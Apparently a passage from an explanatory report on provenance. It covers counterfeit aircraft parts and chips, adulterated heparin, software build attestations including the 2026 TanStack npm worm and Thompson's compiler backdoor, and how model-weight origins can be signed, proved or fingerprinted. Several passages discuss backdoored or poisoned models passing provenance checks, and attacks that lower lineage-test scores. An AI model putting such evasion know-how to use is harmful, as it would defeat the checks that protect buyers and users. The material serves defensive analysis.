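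Some fakes are easier to catch by examination. Ganzarski mentions collision-avoidance transmitters with counterfeit housings and forged identification plates that did not work at all when the FAA tried them. He also describes titanium that reached Boeing and Airbus aircraft with forged certificates from a Chinese supplier. An Italian parts supplier questioned the papers only after noticing small corrosion holes in the metal. The affected aircraft dated from 2019 to 2023, so detection still took years.

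### Counterfeit chips

Testing plays a larger part in electronics. Armed forces keep aircraft and missiles for decades, often long after manufacturers stop making the chips inside them. A repairer who needs one of those chips may have to buy it from a broker who has no papers tracing it to the factory.

The US Senate Armed Services Committee, in *Inquiry into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense Supply Chain* (2012), found about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeits in 2009 and 2010, involving more than a million parts. It traced over a hundred of these cases through the supply chain, and more than 70% led to China. Many of the parts were old chips pulled off scrapped circuit boards, cleaned and relabelled as new.

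Some suspect memory chips ended up in cockpit displays for military transport aircraft. L-3, which made the displays, noticed in 2010 that the chip's failure rate had risen from 8.5% to 27%. The rise was a clear warning to a company with records on many chips, but a buyer who tested only one would probably have been satisfied, since nearly three-quarters still worked.

For *DOD Supply Chain* (2012), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested whether it could buy counterfeit parts. It set up a fictitious company and ordered 16 military-grade parts through online trading platforms. Seven were obsolete or rare, five had to carry a date after production had ended, and four had part numbers that the GAO had made up. Sellers supplied all 16. A laboratory examined the 12 parts in the first two groups and concluded that all were suspected counterfeits.

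All 16 parts the GAO bought were fake, but this is weak evidence of how common fakes are, because the GAO chose from the cheapest offers and mostly asked for parts that an honest seller would struggle to supply. As with AOG, asking the supposed source would have exposed nine of the 16 without a laboratory. The manufacturer could say that it had never made a part with that number, or had stopped making it before the date on the label. The other seven needed a physical examination.

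### What each inspection finds

AS6171, a standard first published by the engineering body SAE International in 2016, sets out how laboratories should look for counterfeit electronic parts. The laboratory first rates the risk, based on the supplier, the type of part and what would happen if the part failed. The rating determines which tests to run and on how many parts. Inspection generally starts with quick methods that leave the part intact and moves on to slower ones, some of which destroy it.

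| Step | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection, with microscopes and solvents | Sanded or recoated surfaces, impossible date codes, reworked metal legs | A carefully relabelled chip, or a used one that still looks new |
| X-ray imaging | An empty package, silicon of the wrong size, internal wiring that differs within one batch | The right silicon sold as a higher grade |
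| Material analysis, including opening some chips | The wrong metal on the legs, or another maker's marks on the silicon | A genuine chip that is worn or stolen |
| Electrical tests | Dead chips, chips of the wrong type, chips that fail at temperatures they should withstand | A used chip with little life left, or an added circuit that the test never activates |

Each step can catch some counterfeits that others miss. A low-grade chip with a convincing new label can pass visual inspection and X-ray, then fail an electrical test at high temperature. A worn chip may pass electrical tests but have solder on its legs from an earlier circuit board. The last entry in the table is more troubling because a circuit added to do harm on a rare signal, the hardware version of a backdoor in model weights, could pass every step.

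Counterfeiters also adapt to the tests. Inspectors used to wipe chips with acetone to see whether a false surface came off. Thomas Sharpe, of the chip distributor and testing company SMT, told the Senate committee in 2011 that newer coatings could withstand acetone, so inspectors needed harsher methods.

Testing also depends on provenance because, to recognise the wrong silicon or wiring, a laboratory needs to know what the right ones look like, ideally from a chip that came straight from the manufacturer. Such a chip may not be available for an obsolete part, and a laboratory that unknowingly uses a fake as its reference will approve every matching fake.

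### Sampling from a mixed lot

A laboratory can inspect the outside of every chip in a delivery, but it can open only some of them, because opening a chip makes it unusable. The most revealing tests therefore tend to cover the fewest chips. They can miss fakes in a mixed delivery, which may occur when a broker combines stock from several sources or deliberately adds fakes to a genuine batch.

Suppose a lot contains N chips, K of them fake, and the laboratory picks n at random for a test that never misses a fake. The chance that the sample contains no fakes at all is

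C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Take a lot of 1,000 chips with 20 fakes. If the laboratory opens three chips, it has a 94% chance of seeing only genuine ones. If it runs electrical tests on 50, the chance is still about 35%. If the electrical test itself catches only half of the fakes that it examines, the chance of passing the lot rises to about 60%.

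The formula also assumes that the sample is random. A seller who expects the inspector to take chips from the start of a reel can put the genuine ones there. A sensible inspector would first sort the lot by markings, date codes and appearance, then sample from each group. This helps when the fakes look different from the rest.

Congress responded to counterfeits with a rule that puts provenance first. Section 818 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2012 directed the Defense Department and its contractors to buy from original manufacturers, their authorised dealers or other trusted suppliers whenever possible. Parts from anywhere else would need inspection, testing and authentication. This order of preference seems about right for chips. Testing is a decent fallback for a buyer with no better source, but the figures above are a good reason not to prefer it.

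### Heparin

Fake heparin passed the standard test for the drug, which manufacturers extract from pig intestines. In late 2007 and early 2008, American patients, many of them on dialysis, had sudden allergic-type reactions to heparin. By April 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had reports of 81 deaths, though it could not say that the drug had caused them all. The supply chain led back to a Chinese plant that the FDA had never inspected, because it had confused the plant's name with another's. The official potency test measured how well a sample slowed the clotting of sheep plasma. *Oversulfated chondroitin sulfate is a contaminant in heparin associated with adverse clinical events* (Guerrini, Beccati and colleagues, 2008) identified the adulterant as a chemically modified form of a cheap substance found in animal cartilage. Contaminated batches passed the test because the adulterant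 also slows clotting. In June 2008 the US Pharmacopeia, which sets the official tests, added nuclear magnetic resonance and capillary electrophoresis, which can reveal which molecules a sample contains. In 2009 it also replaced the sheep-plasma test with one that measures how heparin blocks a particular clotting factor, through a mechanism on which the adulterant has little effect. Someone could in principle design another substance to pass all of these tests, but it would presumably have to be so similar to heparin that selling it would bring little profit.

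## What does a software attestation prove?

A software attestation is much harder to forge than the certificates AOG Technics sent out with its engine parts. But on 11 May 2026 attackers published 84 malicious software packages with genuine attestations. Each attestation correctly identified the project's own repository and release process, so a buyer who checked it would have found nothing wrong.

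### From source code to package

Programmers write software as source code, which people can read, and usually convert it into another form before anyone else uses it. This conversion, called the build, may involve a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, or it may just bundle many files into a few. The developer then uploads the resulting package to a registry for others to download. The main registry for JavaScript, the programming language used on most websites, is npm.

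Suppose the insurer uses an npm package on its claims website. Its engineers can read the source code in a public repository, but they install the file from npm, and whoever uploaded that file could have built it from something else. SLSA, an industry specification for securing the path from source code to package, gives the example of The Great Suspender, a browser extension. An attacker published a version that didn't come from the source code it was supposed to.

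Build provenance is a record that links the package to its source. A record that developers write on their own laptops proves little, since they can write anything, so the usual answer is to let a build platform write it. This is a service, such as GitHub Actions, that runs builds on its own machines. In SLSA's model, a build goes like this:

1. The developer starts the build and supplies settings, such as which repository to use.
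2. The platform's control plane (the part that the platform's operator runs) fetches the source code and sets up an environment for the build.
3. The developer's instructions run in that environment. They may download more code, and they produce the package.
4. The control plane writes the provenance.

The developer controls everything that happens in the third step, so the record is only as reliable as the barrier between the build environment and the control plane.

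### The signed statement

Most build provenance uses a format called in-toto. In-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines a statement with a subject, which lists one or more files by their hashes, and a predicate, which holds the claims about them. A separate field gives the type of predicate, because the same format can carry other claims, such as the results of a security scan. The example statement in GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) is for version 1.2.0 of a package called sigstore and begins with that name and a 128-character hash.

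An attestation must include the file's hash and may also include its name. Verification software matches the attestation to a file only by hash, so nobody can attach a genuine attestation to a different file.

Somebody then has to sign the statement. Traditionally, the signer keeps one private key for years, and a thief who copies it can sign anything until people notice. Sigstore, an open-source project that npm uses, avoids long-lived keys. According to Sigstore's *Overview*, the signing software creates a new pair of keys and sends the public one to a certificate authority, along with a token proving the signer's identity. The authority checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the key to that identity. The software signs the file, discards the private key, and records the signature in a public log that anyone can add to but nobody can delete from.

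The certificate is valid for ten minutes, according to Sigstore's *Fulcio*. A buyer can still check the signature years later, because the log also holds a signed timestamp, which shows whether the signing took place within those ten minutes.

The attestation for an automated build identifies the build process. OpenSSF's *Build provenance for all package registries*, guidance from an industry foundation for open-source security, says that build provenance does not try to link a package to a verified person. A release certificate for a fuel pump has a person's name on it, and that name exposed AOG. The corresponding entry in a build attestation would be something like "the release workflow in this repository", where a workflow is a file of instructions for the build platform.

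The certificate authority accepts a valid token as sufficient proof of identity, so an attacker who obtains one can get a valid certificate. Sigstore's *Security model* acknowledges this and relies on the public log to reveal the misuse. Sigstore's certificate authority doesn't monitor the log, so the people whose identities could be misused have to check it themselves, and many of them presumably never do.

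### The buyer's check

According to SLSA's *Build* guidance on verification, "provenance doesn't do anything unless somebody inspects it". For the insurer, a proper inspection would go roughly as follows:

1. Compute the hash of the downloaded package and compare it with the subject of the statement.
2. Check the signature, and look up the build platform on the insurer's own list of platforms it trusts.
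3. Compare the repository, the type of build and the settings with the expected values, and reject the package if there are any settings the insurer doesn't recognise.
4. If it seems worthwhile, repeat the process for the other packages that went into this one.

The third step is the hard one, because the insurer has to know what to expect. It can accept the first version it sees and check later versions for changes, which is easy but useless if the first version was bad. It can also ask the developer, provided that an attacker can't send the answer instead. In some systems, such as the programming language Go, a package's name is the address of its repository, so the insurer already knows which repository to expect, and that is the most important thing to know.

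npm's *Viewing package provenance* tells users to look for a green check mark, which means the developer published the package with provenance. Clicking the mark brings up the source code, the build instructions and the entry in the public log. Someone who sees the mark without clicking it knows that a provenance record exists but has not compared the record with anything.

Few organisations could run the full check on every package they use, since each may depend on hundreds of others. SLSA therefore lets a trusted verifier run the check once and sign a summary of the result. This summary is probably the closest thing in software to aviation's release certificate, and it shares the weakness that the buyer has to trust somebody else's inspection.

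### What the levels rule out

SLSA grades build provenance by how hard it would be to subvert. Level 0 means no provenance at all.

| Build level | What it requires | What a buyer can rule out | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provenance exists, though perhaps unsigned | Some honest mistakes, such as a release built from code that isn't in the repository | Anyone can forge the record |
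| 2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the provenance | Changes to the package after the build, or a substitute from outside the platform | Tampering during the build |
| 3 | The platform also keeps builds from affecting each other and keeps signing secrets away from the developer's build steps | Tampering during the build, except by an unusually capable attacker | A corrupt platform, bad source code or a dishonest developer |

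According to SLSA, forging Level 2 provenance takes a deliberate attack, but that attack "may be easy to perform". Level 2 therefore doesn't rule out forgery, and mainly deters unsophisticated attackers and people who could lose their jobs.

Still, Level 2 would have caught some real attacks. Attackers used leaked credentials to replace a file that Codecov, a software-testing company, offered its customers for download. Provenance would have shown that the malicious replacement hadn't come from the expected build. It also works against impostors like the "torchtriton" package, because a stranger who registers a convincing name can't produce provenance from the real project's repository. Both defences depend on the buyer requiring provenance and knowing which repository to expect.

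The buyer, rather than the developer, decides which SLSA level to accept. The buyer's list of trusted platforms sets a maximum level for each one. In SLSA's example, one platform is claimed to be Level 3, but the buyer trusts it only to Level 2. A level also covers only one build, so a Level 3 package may contain another package with no provenance. SLSA's designers thought that requiring the same level of every dependency would make progress impossible.

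None of these levels guarantees much about the source code. A platform can faithfully build whatever is in the repository, including malicious code that an employee added. Version 1.2 of SLSA therefore added a Source Track, which has four levels. Level 1 of SLSA's *Source* requirements calls for a version control system, which saves each revision of the code. Level 2 adds a permanent history and signed records of who changed what and when. At Level 3, the repository enforces the organisation's rules on particular branches (parallel lines of work on the same code), such as the one used for releases. At Level 4, two trusted people must agree to every change on those branches.

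The highest SLSA source level lets a buyer rule out a change that one insider made without a second person's review. SLSA gives the example of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, where a contractor with access to the code redirected funds to themselves. A second reviewer might have caught the change. Two colluding insiders could still get a malicious change through, as could one insider whose change looks harmless to the reviewer.

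Source records don't have to go back to the beginning of a project, so software doesn't require back-to-birth traceability either. An organisation makes claims only about revisions after it adopts a given level, and if it switches off a control, it has to start again from a new revision. A backdoor from an earlier year can therefore remain in the code even when every later change has two signatures.

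SLSA also does not cover developers who are malicious from the start. Its example is SpySheriff, which claimed to remove spyware but was itself malicious. Perfect provenance would have correctly identified SpySheriff's makers without showing that the program was harmful.

### The TanStack packages

TanStack is a collection of free software for building websites. According to OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, attackers published two malicious versions of each of 42 TanStack packages between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC. One of those packages alone has over 12.7 million downloads a week. The malicious versions stole passwords and keys from the machines of people who installed them, then used those to infect other packages. By the end of the day, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had found 373 malicious versions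 across 169 npm packages, including Mistral AI's official software for connecting to its models.

The attackers got their own code to run inside TanStack's real release process, then published under that process's identity. They did this without forging anything or changing the release workflow, and Unit 42 found that they had not needed a stolen password to get in.

If the insurer had run the full check on one of these packages, the hash would have matched, the signature would have been valid, and every entry it could compare with its expectations would have been correct. The platform was GitHub's, the repository was TanStack's, and the workflow was the one TanStack used for releases, run on the main branch.

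TanStack's documents were authentic, but the product was bad, so better protection against forgery would have made no difference. Asking the issuer would not have helped either, because GitHub could truthfully confirm that the workflow had run and Sigstore that it had issued the certificate. Asking the issuer did expose AOG, whose documents were false, although some of the parts may have been good.

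Unit 42 called this the first documented worm to publish malicious npm packages with valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance. In its own analysis, SLSA argues that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2 because GitHub's platform did not isolate builds as Level 3 requires. One build could affect a later one, and code inside the build could reach the signing identity. SLSA concludes that a platform meeting Level 3 would have blocked this route.

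SLSA has an interest in defending its standard, but it seems to be right about this, since its requirements explicitly prohibit both of those failures. The confusion over levels also shows how easily even specialists can mistake a valid signature for proof of Level 3.

Isolation would not have fixed the badly configured workflow that first let the attackers in. According to SLSA, such mistakes are outside its scope, and this one could have let the attackers steal passwords instead. Moving to Level 3 on GitHub also requires developers to use a shared workflow instead of writing their own, so they have to trust whoever maintains it.

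SLSA treats provenance as a record of what happened and leaves it to the buyer's policy to determine whether that was good enough. This division is sensible, but a policy can only be applied to the facts available, and SLSA acknowledges that no policy applied to TanStack's attestations alone could have protected the buyer. The insurer would have needed a stricter rule beforehand, such as refusing any platform that it had not itself assessed as Level 3. That rule would have excluded every package with only npm's standard provenance, including the good ones.

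The best clue, which was outside the attestation, was that both runs that published malicious packages failed. TanStack's own tests had caught a problem, and the workflow never reached its normal publishing step, but the packages were already on npm. The SLSA project thinks an alarm for packages published by failed runs would have detected the attack within minutes. Standard provenance verification tools don't check whether the run succeeded. The alarm is well worth having, though an attacker who knew about it could try to make the run succeed.

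Three weeks later, attackers used a compromised GitHub account to publish malicious versions of 32 npm packages, according to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026). Level 3 would probably not have helped much, because the attackers could write to the repository. However, BoostSecurity Labs' *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) found that the valid provenance recorded a throwaway branch, which a buyer's policy could have rejected.

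### Thompson's compiler

A package may contain a backdoor even if its source code is clean and its build platform is isolated. Ken Thompson explained how this could happen in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984).

The argument depends on a compiler being a program itself. Its developers use the old version to compile the source code of a new one. Thompson altered a compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret way in. Nobody could find this by reading the login program's source code, since the compiler added it afterwards. But anyone who read the compiler's source code would have seen the alteration.

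So Thompson made a second alteration. Whenever the compiler detected that it was compiling a compiler, it inserted both alterations into the new one. Thompson could then delete them from the source code. After that, clean source code for the compiler would produce a corrupt compiler, which would add a backdoor to the login program even if that program's source code was clean. Thompson concluded that no amount of scrutinising source code can protect people from code they have no reason to trust.

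Build provenance for that login program could be entirely accurate about the source code, platform and compiler, and the insurer could read every line of the source code without finding anything wrong. The insurer could also ask for the compiler's provenance, and then for the provenance of the compiler that compiled it. SLSA recognises that this has to stop somewhere, and gives "the compiler's compiler's compiler's … compiler" as its example of something that will have no provenance.

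Thompson showed that the attack is possible, and so even an accurate record of inputs can't show that a tool is safe if everybody has just assumed it is. He didn't show that the attack is common, and for most buyers a stolen password is surely a more pressing worry than a corrupt compiler.

### Repeating the build

Somebody else can test a provenance claim more directly by rebuilding the package from the source code listed in the record and checking whether the result is identical. No airline could do this with a fuel pump, because two pumps from the same production line are never exactly alike.

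SLSA calls a build reproducible if repeating it with the same inputs gives bit-for-bit identical output, and "verified reproducible" if two or more independent platforms have confirmed the result. Comparing the outputs is easy because it only takes two hashes. The comparison tests the record of how the package was built, but it doesn't measure how well the package works.

Independent rebuilders take the public source code, build it on their own machines and publish the results. A buyer can then compare the rebuilt package with the original or use the rebuilt one instead. In the TanStack case, the attackers had corrupted the original build environment, which rebuilders would not have shared. A clean rebuild would have produced a different file from the one on npm, and comparing the two would have revealed tampering that the attestation could not show.

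The benefit depends on the rebuilders being independent. Suppose each of three rebuilders has a 1% chance of being corrupt in a given year. If those chances are unrelated, all three will be corrupt in the same year about once in a million years, and they would also have to produce the same false result. But if all three run the same build software, and there is a 1% chance that it contains a flaw an attacker can use, the chance that all three fail together is back to about 1%. SLSA warns about this kind of shared software.

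Thompson's compiler is an extreme case because if every rebuilder uses it, they all get the same backdoor and their hashes match. Diverse double-compiling can detect this. Someone compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler contains nothing that isn't in its source code and its build is reproducible, this second result should be identical to it. If they differ, something is wrong with one of the compilers or with the build. The method works as long as the unrelated compiler doesn't contain the same backdoor.

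Rebuilding can't protect against malicious source code, because honest rebuilders will produce the same malicious software from it. To use rebuilding, companies that keep their source code private would have to show it to several outside rebuilders, which many would refuse to do, or run several independent build systems themselves, which SLSA describes as likely to be "prohibitively expensive".

The same inputs must also produce exactly the same bits, and those inputs include much more than the source code. The rebuilder needs the same settings and the same versions of the compiler and every other package used in the build. If the build process writes the current time into its output, or adds files in whatever order the machine reads them, two builds will differ even if nobody has tampered with either. SLSA's first draft had a fourth level that fixed the exact version of every input, barred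 undeclared inputs and called for reproducible builds. The current specification treats reproducibility as optional because some builds can't easily achieve it.

If two packages differ by even one bit, their hashes will look completely unrelated, and comparing the hashes won't show whether the difference is a timestamp or a backdoor. A match is therefore strong evidence that the package came from the stated inputs, but a mismatch may mean only that the build was never reproducible. A buyer who gets a mismatch has to compare the files and explain every difference.

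## What can be proved about where model weights came from?

A publisher can prove fairly easily that a weight file is the one it released. Proving how it made the file is much harder, and the strongest method so far covers only small amounts of extra training. When records are missing, a buyer can compare the weights with those of known models, which often reveals a shared ancestor.

### Signing the files

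A model usually arrives as a folder holding the weights, some configuration files and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes. The OpenSSF Model Signing format covers the whole folder with one signature. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that the signing software lists every file with its hash and then signs the list. To check its download, the insurer names the signer it expects. Its software then checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list.

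Almost anyone can sign a model. OMS accepts Sigstore identities, company certificates, self-signed certificates, and bare keys. With a bare key, the insurer has to find out whose key it is some other way.

The time of signing also matters because an insider could swap the weights between the end of training and publication. A signature added at publication would then cover the wrong file. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) therefore recommends signing as early as possible, and again at release.

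The Coalition for Secure AI says that signing does not inherently guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. Google went too far when it announced the first stable version of the signing software in April 2025 and wrote that signing guarantees that "each model user can trust the model", provided nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out that signing only the weights also leaves the other files open to changes that affect behaviour.

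Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle hub has adopted the same signing format. Hugging Face, a much bigger hub, has long let developers sign uploads with their own keys, but *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) found that few did, probably because managing keys is tedious. Nobody seems to publish a count of signed models across all the hubs.

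Many people run quantized copies of signed models. Quantizing stores each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a cheaper machine. It also changes the model's hash, so the original signature doesn't cover the copy. The person who made the copy can sign it, but *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that this proves only who released it. A dishonest converter could sign a sabotaged copy too.

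### Lists of ingredients

An AI bill of materials is a structured list of what went into a model, such as its base model, datasets, software and licences. A model card gives some of the same information in prose. Both contain broader claims than a signature does, with less evidence to support them. The maker can type any name in the "base model" field, and a false entry can be detected from the weights only by comparing them with those of the named base model.

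Tan and colleagues propose tying the bill of materials to the file's hash and signing both, as a build attestation does for software. The signed bill could still be false or mostly empty. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 159,000 Hugging Face models, which found that only 14% disclosed their training datasets and 32% specified a licence.

A bill of materials is most useful after something goes wrong. If researchers find poisoned examples in a public dataset, a company with accurate bills for all its models can look up which ones were trained on it. Without those bills, the company has to ask every supplier, and some won't know.

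### Signed records of training

An attested training pipeline produces a more detailed record, linked to one run. In the design that Tan and colleagues describe, the record covers:

- the datasets, with their versions or hashes and the rules for sampling from them
- the training code and configuration
- the software environment and the type of chip
- the main settings, including the random seeds
- the start and end times, a checksum of the logs, and the hash of the resulting weights.

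The trainer signs all this, and the buyer's system checks it before admitting the model. If the evidence is poor, the system can block or quarantine the model. The paper is a four-page proposal with no experimental results. Its planned measurements include the delay for each model and the number of harmless models wrongly stopped, so neither is known yet for any model size.

A signature does not prove that a record is true. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends treating every attestation as a claim by a named party. The buyer decides which parties to trust, and stops trusting any that turn out to have lied. This should work fairly well for a large company with a reputation to lose, but it works less well for a stranger who can open another account. In either case, a false statement about training data may never be discovered.

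The buyer can rely less on the trainer's honesty if the training record comes from a trusted execution environment, which is protected hardware that can sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs. The buyer then has to trust the hardware maker, and also needs some assurance that the trainer described those inputs accurately.

### Proving a fine-tune mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a computation followed stated rules without revealing the private data in it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) applies this to LoRA fine-tuning. Its system proves that a released model came from a particular public starting model, through a declared training procedure, using data the trainer had committed to.

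The trainer first publishes a commitment to the dataset, which, much like a hash, fixes the contents without revealing them. A checkable procedure then picks the examples for each training step. The trainer proves that it calculated each step correctly, and the system combines all the proofs into one.

The final proof is about 4 to 6 megabytes, and a buyer can check it in under a fifth of a second. The trainer does nearly all the computation. Proving one step takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds for adapters of rank 8 or 16 and texts of 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that rate, proving 1,000 steps one after another would take roughly five to nine hours. The system also replaces some of the usual arithmetic with approximations that are easier to prove, which made the models 2 to 3% worse by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

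That seems practical for an insurer's adapter. Akgül and colleagues report the computation needed for different adapter ranks and text lengths, and it would presumably rise with the size of the base model. Their figures do not apply to pretraining, which changes every weight and takes far more steps. Their proof starts from the public base model, so it does not show how the base model's maker trained it.

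The proof also can't show that the data was good. A trainer who commits to a poisoned dataset and trains on it as declared will still get a valid proof.

### Why buyers can't just repeat the training

With ordinary software, an independent party can repeat the build and compare hashes. This is rarely possible for model weights. The training data is often private, and few buyers could afford to train a large model a second time. Even a buyer with the data and the money would probably get a different file.

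Part of the problem is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4 and rounds that to 100. Adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but they still round, so the order in which they add numbers can change the answer.

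Training involves an enormous number of sums spread over many chips, and their order can depend on the type of chip, the software and the number of machines sharing the work. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a tiny difference caused by a change in order can grow. Engineers can force a fixed order, which usually slows training, but anyone rebuilding the weights would still need matching equipment and a complete record of the run.

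Liu and Tsai studied quantization, which is far simpler than training. They examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories in GGUF, a popular format for quantized models, and none recorded enough to meet their standard for an exact rebuild. By comparison, more than 96% of packages in Debian, a free operating system, pass a similar test. Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four unusually well-documented repositories. The published information was enough for one of them. On standard PC processors, they could reproduce seven after working out two missing details: a compiler setting and the precision the publisher used for each part of the model.

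This gap would be easy to close, because using the right compiler setting from the start made the output identical on both types of machine tested, with no measurable loss of quality.

Before quantizing a model, some publishers run it over a sample text to find out which weights matter most. Liu and Tsai also repeated this step for one model, with the same text and software version. None of the 186 sets of values matched exactly, though the typical difference was only about 0.005%. When they quantized the model using their own values, 141 of its 335 blocks of weights came out different. Running a model over a sample text involves no learning, so a full training run is surely harder to repeat.

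A rebuilder could accept a close match, but this leaves room for tampering. In Liu and Tsai's tests on quantized files, changes scattered over up to about 0.2% of the weights could be mistaken for innocent differences between machines. A small, targeted change could also escape their statistical check.

### Measuring ancestry

A lineage test compares two sets of weights and estimates whether they share an ancestor, without needing records from the maker. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) describes a lineage test that needs no test data and doesn't run either model.

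Their method depends on residual blocks, which make up most of a modern language model. Each block calculates a correction and adds it to its input. In the blocks they use, the input goes through one matrix, W_in, then a simple non-linear function, then a second matrix, W_out. The test goes like this:

1. For each block, multiply the two matrices to get M = W_out W_in. This is a square matrix with d rows, where d is the width of the model.
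2. Subtract the part that all trained models tend to share: R = M − (tr(M)/d) I. Here tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries of M, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
3. Write out the entries of R as one long list and scale it to length 1. Call the result φ.
4. Pair up the blocks of models A and B to get the best overall match, then average the similarity over all L pairs:

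score(A, B) = (1/L) Σ φ_A · φ_B

Two identical models score 1, and unrelated ones score close to 0. Without the subtraction, independently trained models look slightly related, because training pushes M towards a multiple of the identity matrix in any model of this type.

Multiplying the matrices also makes it harder to disguise where weights came from. Renumbering the internal units of a block reorders W_in and W_out without changing what the model does, and the changes cancel in M. When Thakur and Khoury did this to fine-tuned versions of four well-known models, a direct comparison of weights lost more than 93% of its signal, while their score stayed the same.

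They tested the method on small language models of about 30 million parameters (another word for weights):

| Second model in the pair | Pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Quantized copy | 6 | At least 0.999 |
| Copy with a LoRA adapter added in | 3 | At least 0.996 |
| Fine-tuned copy | 3 | About 0.98 |
| Copy with 30 to 70% of its weights removed | 9 | At least 0.855 |
| New model trained to imitate the first | 3 | About 0.002 |
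| Independently trained model | 21 | At most 0.004 |

Every related pair scored far above every unrelated pair, so there were no errors. The LoRA result is especially useful because the score can link a full-size model to its base even after someone adds an adapter.

The method also worked when public models were compared with Meta's LLaMA-2. Two ordinary fine-tunes scored above 0.99. CodeLlama, which Meta made by training LLaMA-2 much further on computer code, scored 0.336. Seven independently trained models of the same shape scored near zero. Random directions in a space this large would typically score about 0.00004. According to the paper's text, all seven scores are below 0.00005 in absolute value, but its list gives 0.0004 for one of them, OpenLLaMA. The discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion, because CodeLlama's score is still more than 800 times OpenLLaMA's.

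### What the score can't settle

Perfect results on a few dozen pairs don't establish a low error rate. Two models count as related under the test if their score is higher than every score between the reference model and independent models. With seven independent models for comparison, the smallest possible p-value is 1/8, which is weak evidence by the usual statistical standards. A buyer who wanted a p-value of 1/100 would need 99 independently trained models of the same shape, and far fewer exist for most designs.

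The test also requires the weights of both models, which must have the same depth and width. An attacker who knows the method can lower the score. In an experiment on small networks, such an attack reduced the score to the level of an unrelated model while raising the network's error by only 1.5%. So although a high score is good evidence of shared ancestry, a low score is much weaker evidence against it when the model comes from a suspicious source.

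The score is the same in whichever order two models are compared, so it shows whether they are related but not which descends from the other. If the insurer's model scores 0.98 against another company's, either may descend from the other, or both may descend from a third. Dates and release records may resolve this, but the weights alone won't. The score also doesn't show who owns a model or whether its maker had permission to use the base model.

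Being derived from a reputable model doesn't guarantee that a model is safe either. Fine-tuning barely lowers the score, so a fine-tune of a reputable model would probably score about as high with a backdoor as without one. And a model trained to imitate another scores near zero, even though it may have picked up some of the other model's flaws.

### Two other lineage tests

Cisco's Model Provenance Kit first compares how two models are built, then examines their weights if that comparison is inconclusive. It combines five measurements, including the geometry of the numbers that represent words and a direct comparison of sampled weights. A buyer who doesn't know which model to compare against can instead use it to search the stored fingerprints of about 150 base models for likely relatives.

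Cisco tested the kit on 111 pairs of models, and it misclassified four. All four involved drastic changes, such as shrinking a model from 12 layers to 4, so they were apparently related pairs that the kit failed to recognize. If so, it missed 4 of the 55 related pairs, or about 7%.

The kit seems to have raised no false alarms on the 56 unrelated pairs, but that result is consistent with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 5%. Even at a rate of 1%, checking one model against 150 unrelated ones would produce at least one false match 78% of the time, if errors were independent. Cisco deliberately included hard cases, so the kit may do better on typical models. Still, a match from a search is probably best treated as a lead to check.

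The two tests also define "related" differently. Cisco counts a smaller imitation of a model as its relative, while Thakur and Khoury count an imitation trained from scratch as unrelated. The tests could therefore give a buyer opposite answers about the same two models, even if both work correctly.

Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, try to identify a model's direct parent. They subtract the child's weights from the parent's and add the result to the weights from which the parent's training began. The resulting third model represents what fine-tuning changed. They then ask all three models the same questions and use a small trained network to check whether the answers fit together as they should for a parent and child.

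For models based on Llama 3.1 8B, the method recognised 97% of true relationships and wrongly accepted 2% of false ones. For the Qwen2.5 1.5B family, the figures were 99% and 1%. In one set of image classifiers, typical scores fell from about 0.85 for parents to 0.55 for grandparents and 0.42 for great-grandparents, so the score gives some indication of how many generations separate two models.

This extra detail depends on having some records, although the method is meant to make up for missing ones. Shang and colleagues assume that a trusted authority holds the parent model's starting weights and a suitable set of questions. Llama's starting weights weren't available, so they used the published base model as the starting point and treated its first fine-tunes as the parents.

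The test also does worse when someone trains a new model to imitate a stolen one. On image classifiers, it detected 76% of the better imitations and only 36% of the worst. The paper describes the 76% result as "almost perfect detection", although the test missed about one in four. Removing many of a model's weights also weakens the test, particularly for language models, but it damages the model too.

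### Composer 2 and Kimi

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. Its announcement presented the model as Cursor's own and named no outside base. According to AI Productivity's *Cursor Caught Using Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as Composer 2's Base Model*, a developer then looked at requests to the model and found a name starting with "kimi-k2p5". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

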